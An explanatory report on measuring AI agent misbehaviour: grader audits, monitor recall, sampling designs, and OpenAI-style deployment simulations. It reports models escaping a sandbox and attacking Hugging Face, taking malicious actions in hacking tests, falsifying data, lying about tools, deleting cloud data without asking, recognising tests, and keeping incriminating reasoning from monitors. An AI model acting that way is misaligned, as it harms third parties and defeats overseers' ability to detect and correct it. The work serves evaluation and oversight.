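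With a yes-or-no grade, the tuned estimator is the same as post-stratification into flagged and unflagged runs. The experts can get a more precise estimate by setting the number of reviews in each stratum before the audit. Neyman allocation would give 164 of the 1,000 reviews to flagged runs and the other 836 to unflagged runs, for an expected margin of ±0.56 points. The table compares the methods, ignoring the small finite-population correction.

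| Method, with 1,000 trusted labels | Margin of error (points) | Random labels needed for the same margin without a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | ±0.91 | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.17 | 600 |
| Difference estimator | ±0.88 | 1,080 |
| Tuned difference estimator | ±0.72 | 1,600 |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged runs | ±0.56 | 2,600 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than the trusted labels alone because it uses the audit only to estimate r and f, and does not use the number of bad runs the experts found. It is better suited to cases where r and f come from a separate, larger set of labels, provided the grader makes the same mistakes there.

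For rare behaviour, the tuned estimator multiplies the value of each random label by about 1/(1 − precision × recall). A precision of 53% and a recall of 73% give 1.6, as in the table. A factor of ten would require the grader to have about 95% for both. If the audit finds no missed runs, the evaluator should use the exact bounds from the previous section.

Pinterest uses a labelled sample even when it scores all of its traffic. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company compares versions of its service in about 100 experiments a day. A classifier scores every item, and the system divides the scores into ranges. It estimates what share of each range belongs to a given category from a labelled daily probability sample, then applies these shares to the traffic in each experiment. In about 300 checks, the 95% interval contained the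 estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. A language model produced the direct labels, so the checks don't reveal mistakes that the model makes consistently.

In one experiment, Pinterest filtered out items with high scores for a category. Direct labelling showed that the category's share of views fell by 0.70 points, while the score-based method estimated a fall of 1.03 points. The gap may be due to chance, but filtering on the same score used for measurement could also change how often remaining items with a given score belong to the category. A company that blocks agent actions according to a monitor's score should therefore audit the monitor again after introducing the block.

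### Sampling where the grader is least certain

If a grader gives a probability instead of a yes or no, the evaluator can also use it to choose which runs to audit. Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès proposed this in 2024 as active statistical inference. The evaluator samples a run more often when the grader is likely to be wrong about it, records the sampling probability π, and uses the trusted label in the difference estimator. For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted probability p, one simple rule makes π proportional to the smaller of p and 1 − p. A run with a score of 0.5 is ten times as likely to be audited as a run with a score of 0.05 or 0.95.

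Zrnic and Candès select each unit independently, so the sample size varies. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* explains why this is inconvenient and can also make the estimate less precise. If the grader's probabilities are too high on average, most sampled runs add a negative correction, and a sample that happens to be large makes the total correction too negative. The paper's alternative, conditional Poisson sampling, in effect repeats the draw until it has exactly n units. This repetition changes the inclusion probabilities, so the software first adjusts the probabilities used in each draw to make the final inclusion probabilities match the planned ones.

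The experiments used samples of 100 to 1,000 labels, with 5,000 repetitions. The new method and the simple random sampling baseline both used the difference estimator, so any gain came from choosing better units to label. The new method's typical error was 9% to 10% lower for two questions in an American political survey, 15% lower for average income in four states, and 42% lower for a regression coefficient in census data. Simple random sampling would need about 23% more labels to reduce its error by 10%, and about three times as many to reduce it by 42%. On a fifth dataset, about protein structures, the error was not significantly different. The fixed-size method was never significantly worse than independent selection, and it was 3% to 4% better in the two states where the income predictor was most biased.

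A badly calibrated predictor can make active sampling less accurate than simple random sampling. In the paper's survey experiment, the predictor was distorted so that it put Donald Trump's approval at 65% when it was actually 30%. The typical error was then 86% higher than with simple random sampling. A respondent with a true 50% chance of approving appeared to have a 95% chance, so the method rarely sampled the people whose answers were hardest to predict. When it did sample one, the prediction error received a large weight. The paper recommends simple random sampling in such cases, or using a different predictor to choose the sample.

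These tests estimated averages and regression coefficients, not the frequency of rare misbehaviour. When a behaviour is rare, few runs score above 0.5, so sampling by uncertainty is nearly the same as Pinterest's sampling by risk. Uncertainty sampling therefore needs the same minimum sampling probability, because a run in which the agent hides its misbehaviour well may score close to zero.

### How many trusted labels an audit needs

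In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built automatic graders to look for four kinds of flaw in agent logs, such as a test that exposes the answer or a tool that doesn't work. They calculated how many logs an evaluator needs for three purposes.

If no flaws turn up, an evaluator needs about 75 logs to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more when human reviewers notice 80% of flaws, or 120 when an automatic grader notices 50%. The 3/n rule, adjusted for recall (the share of flaws noticed), gives these numbers: 3/(0.8 × 0.05) = 75 and 3/(0.5 × 0.05) = 120. A sample of about 200 logs estimates the flaw rate to within 5 points if the true rate is below 10%, and to within about 8 points if it is 40%. That is enough to tell whether a flaw is common, but far too few logs to measure rare behaviour.

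Measuring the grader's recall takes the most work, because only bad runs provide information about it. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed bad runs. With that many, the interval would extend down to about 78% if the true recall is 85%. Finding 100 bad runs by random sampling means reading about 1,000 logs if 10% of runs are bad, and about 100,000 if 0.1% are.

To find more cases, they aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged logs from each benchmark. They then weighted each log by the inverse of its selection probability. They still had trouble finding 100 cases, so their estimates of recall are imprecise. For the better of the two graders, the 95% interval for recall was 58% to 84% for exposed answers and 42% to 100% for broken tools. Across the four flaws and two underlying models, estimated recall ranged from 17% to 93%, and the false positive rate from 3% to 16%.

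The grader with the higher recall flagged 74% of logs with broken tools and 11% of those without. If 1% of logs had broken tools, it would flag 11.6% of all logs, and 94% of those flags would be false. The other grader flagged 17% of logs with broken tools and 8% of those without. A Rogan–Gladen correction divides by the difference between those two rates, 0.09, which would multiply any error in the measured rate by about 11.

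The graders' errors also depended on the environment. The graders flagged almost every log from CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, for improper access to information, probably because looking for hidden information is part of the task. In CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce published research, the graders treated missing software packages as a fault, although installing them is part of the test. An evaluator who measured f on ordinary coding tasks and applied it to hacking tasks would get a badly wrong correction.

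Trusted labels can contain errors too. Mohl and colleagues' reviewers could see the automatic verdicts while grading the test logs. This helped them find flaws they would otherwise have missed, but it may also have made them agree with the automatic graders too often. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three human reviewers had about 3 points higher recall than a single reviewer, measured against expert labels. Every correction in this section moves the estimate towards the result the trusted reviewers would have reached by labelling everything themselves, including their mistakes.

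### No serious alerts in tens of millions of runs

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the monitor had examined tens of millions of runs over five months. It raised no alerts at the highest severity, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming, and about 1,000 at moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests.

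The count of zero top-level alerts in the monitored runs has no sampling error, and it shows that the monitor rarely or never raises such an alert by mistake. Its implications for the agents' behaviour depend on the monitor's recall. If there were B serious cases and the monitor caught each one independently with probability r, the chance of no alerts would be (1 − r)^B. With 95% confidence, a recall of 50% would allow at most 4 serious cases, a recall of 10% would allow 28, and a recall of 1% would allow 298. If the monitor can't detect a certain kind of scheming at all, the absence of alerts sets no limit on how often it happened.

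OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, which is some evidence of good recall. If there had been 20 such reports, for example, the monitor's recall for similar cases would be at least 86% with 95% confidence. But employees can report only what they notice, and a scheming agent would try to avoid being noticed.

A random audit of unflagged runs would avoid this bias, but it would have to be very large to give a tight bound. By the 3/n rule, if there were 30 million runs, an upper bound of 100 serious cases would require about 900,000 reviews that found none. A smaller audit could still reveal whether the monitor misses more common kinds of misbehaviour.

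Testers can also plant known cases of serious misbehaviour and count how many the monitor catches. This measures recall with far fewer reviews, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour the testers think of. OpenAI did something similar with a real case after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the expanded system would catch a repeat of that attack, but it can't be used to estimate recall for other attacks, because it covers one incident that OpenAI already knew about when it expanded the system.

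## Estimating behaviour in a deployment that has not happened yet

A developer deciding whether to release version 3 of an agent needs to know how it will behave in runs that haven't happened yet. The developer can use a probability sample of September's log to estimate how often version 2 broke rules that month. But version 3's November runs aren't in any log, so they have zero probability of inclusion under any sampling design, and design-based inference can't estimate how often they will break rules. A forecast has to combine a sample of observable behaviour with an assumption about how future runs will resemble it. The sample's margin of error doesn't account for the risk that this assumption is wrong.

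### Reweighting tests to the expected mix of tasks

The simplest way to forecast is to apply the stratified estimator to the new model's test results. The evaluator sorts the test tasks into types and weights each type's rate of bad runs by that type's expected share of deployment.

Suppose 500 test tasks are ordinary coding, where the new model breaks a rule 1% of the time, and 500 are server administration, where it does so 9% of the time. The raw rate across all 1,000 tasks is 5%. If 95% of the deployed agent's work will be coding and the rest server administration, the forecast is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 9% = 1.4%. The standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, nearly all of it from the coding tasks, so the forecast would be almost as precise with far fewer server tasks.

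*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) gives the formal conditions for such a forecast. Every type of task that will occur in deployment must also occur in the tests. Within each type, outcomes must have the same distribution in the tests as in deployment, so that only the mix of task types changes, which statisticians call covariate shift.

Evaluators may know a few totals for the expected mix of runs, such as the share with server access and the share that last over an hour, but not the share with both. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) deals with a similar problem in predicting values across a map. It uses calibration weighting, a survey method that weights the sample to match each known total. Weights that match the two totals separately may still give the wrong share of long runs with server access, which matters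 if those runs are especially risky.

The assumption about behaviour within each type is harder to defend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI gave the model simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. Most classifications would put all these runs in one task type, but the rate was 12% or 0.4% depending on the wording of the instructions.

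*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a more elaborate adjustment on mathematics problems. It used results on an established set of problems to predict performance on altered versions, correcting for the observed differences between them. The predictions were too optimistic when the logic of the problems had changed and, to a lesser extent, when only surface details such as the numbers had changed. The paper proposes assuming a limit on how strongly unobserved differences might affect the result, then reporting the worst case within that limit. The resulting range included the true performance once the assumed effect was large enough, but evaluators still have to decide what size of effect is plausible.

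### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete records of its own work, in separate calls, and classify each as a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The cues in its reasoning were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

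Weighting can't correct for a model recognising that it is being tested. About 95% of real conversations don't look like tests, and weighting would have to represent them with the very few test runs that don't look like tests either. In one group of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 recognised 99.99% of about 10,000 runs as tests, which leaves about one run to represent nearly all real use.

A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that its alignment was under evaluation in 26.8% of the scheming tests, 1.2% of tests for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly) and 0.018% of real conversations. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better because it expects someone to check, or more carelessly because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

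Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. But across Apollo's tests, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly for this reason and partly because it had only three days for testing.

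Rewriting tests to look more natural helps somewhat. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), a classifier that uses a model's internal activity classified 14.8% of the original test prompts as resembling real use. Random rewriting barely changed this figure (15.1%). Targeted rewriting raised it to 26.4%, which still left almost three-quarters of the prompts classified as tests.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

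Another approach is to start from real use and change only the model. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Software draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and removes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
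4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast for the new model's deployment.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

Because the conversations are a probability sample of recent use, evaluators don't have to define task types or guess their shares. The forecast still depends on people bringing similar conversations to the new model and on the regenerated responses matching what the live service would produce. It also covers only one response at a time, so it can't show how users would react to the new model over a longer exchange. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

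The forecast is a rate per turn, so long conversations count for more than short ones.

The sampling frame left out a large part of OpenAI's traffic. It contained only ChatGPT conversations with the GPT-5 series' Thinking models, which reason before they answer, and excluded:

- users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats
- OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise customers
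- the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments

The main results therefore describe ordinary chat much better than they describe agents. The check after release used the same restricted traffic, so it couldn't test whether the forecasts would hold for the excluded users.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four successive models to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after the release, but before any of them had looked at the outcomes.

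OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across the 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes works out at about 0.88, and using the previous model's rates as the forecast would have given 0.87.

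Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a better test. The baseline was OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts selected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. They cover only disallowed content, such as hate or extremism. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts, so they couldn't indicate a direction. Nine of the 13 cases were retrospective. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, which is little better than guessing.

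A forecast that assumes the previous model's rate will not change is harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better than the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). On a simpler measure of error, the simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9.

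However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. The natural warning sign is a forecast far from the previous rate. The table shows the five forecasts that differed from the previous rate by more than a factor of two. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
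| Mentioning that it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three rates moved in the forecast direction, two of them by almost exactly the forecast amount. The other two behaviours were forecast to become much rarer but became more common. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This behaviour was 21 times as common as forecast. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional errors of this size make it hard to know whether a large predicted change is real.

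The large gain for lying about tools and the large losses for made-up facts and calculator hacking dominate the average score. The comparison therefore depends on very few observations, and its p-value of 0.66 doesn't show that the simulation is useless. The evidence that simulation beats the selected prompts is also fairly weak. The forecasts that Williams and colleagues registered before release were not significantly better than the prompts (p = 0.13). Their revised forecasts were significantly better (p = 0.006), but correcting an error in the prompts' estimates raised the p-value to 0.047, and they don't treat this result as confirmatory.

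### Separating a poor environment from a change in conversations

After the release, Williams and colleagues could find out why forecasts had failed. They had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses to conversations from its own deployment as well as to those from GPT-5.2's. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / observed rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / observed rate)

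The first factor holds the model and software fixed, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second holds the model and the population of conversations fixed, so it measures the difference between the simulated environment and the live service. The two can partly cancel if one is an increase and the other a decrease.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The estimate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live service, which they have since fixed.

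A larger sample would only have narrowed the interval around 1.7. An evaluator has the same problem if they have a good random sample of tasks but run the agent with different tools or settings.

A developer can run a similar check before release by regenerating the old model's responses and comparing them with those it gave in deployment. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, which is closer to the observed 63.4. Applying this correction to all nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures reduces the average error only from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4, because it makes some forecasts worse. The correction assumes that the simulated environment distorts both models' behaviour equally, which is doubtful if the new model uses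 its tools differently.

The change in conversations mattered less here, but these were successive versions of the same product. A model with new abilities may attract new kinds of work, and old conversations can't show how it would behave on that work. Rates can also vary considerably within one deployment, so Williams and colleagues now think sampling only the most recent traffic might have worked better than sampling the whole period.

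### Simulating an agent's tools

A realistic environment is much harder to provide for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run, each of which can read or change files and servers outside the conversation. Restoring all of these to their earlier state is often impossible, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

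Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' outputs. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI staff, drawn at random from the runs for which they had the complete state of the code. The simulator could consult the original run, execute commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past tool outputs and use read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw one real and one simulated ending of the same run and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

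This shows only that one judge couldn't tell the endings apart, and the rates of misbehaviour could still differ. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 repeated its own runs, and OpenAI reports that the resulting rates were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. The original run also helps the simulator less when the new model takes a different path, as it may well do when it misbehaves in a new way.

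OpenAI has since used the method for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, in simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). If the tasks were independent, chance alone would hardly ever produce a difference this large.

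However, the simulation was less convincing than in the earlier trial. The judge picked Astra's simulated ending as the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only the tasks where neither model showed this awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Those tasks could still include some where a model suspected it was being evaluated but didn't write that down.

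The monitor may also be less reliable for one model than for the other. It judges misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. To take invented figures, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and most of the improvement would disappear. A forecast that compares two models therefore needs an audit of the grader on both.

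OpenAI describes the result as a signal about internal risk, not a direct measure of safety for outside users. Even within the company, coding tasks for staff are a different population from hacking evaluations like the one in which agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Evaluators outside the company don't have its private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people in these conversations got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 regenerate the final response in each. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of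 two models would misbehave less in a given way, they were right 63.9% of the time.

WildChat is much worse at predicting behaviour that involves tools. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which tests more models, found errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents as for the rest. Short chats from 2023 can't represent long coding runs in 2026. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

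Outside evaluators also lack the model's private reasoning, which many of the graders use. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for one kind, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled. Evaluators without early access to a model can't make a forecast before its release.

The most important thing outside evaluators lack may be the observed rates after release. Sheahan and Carroll could measure the error in estimates from WildChat only for OpenAI's models, because they had OpenAI's production data. They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, and the ranking largely matched one from an established set of synthetic tests. But matching rankings don't show that either method gives the right rates, and an OpenAI model did the grading. Sheahan and Carroll suggest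 that AI companies check public datasets against their own private traffic. If companies published the errors separately for each kind of misbehaviour, outside evaluators would know which of their forecasts to trust.
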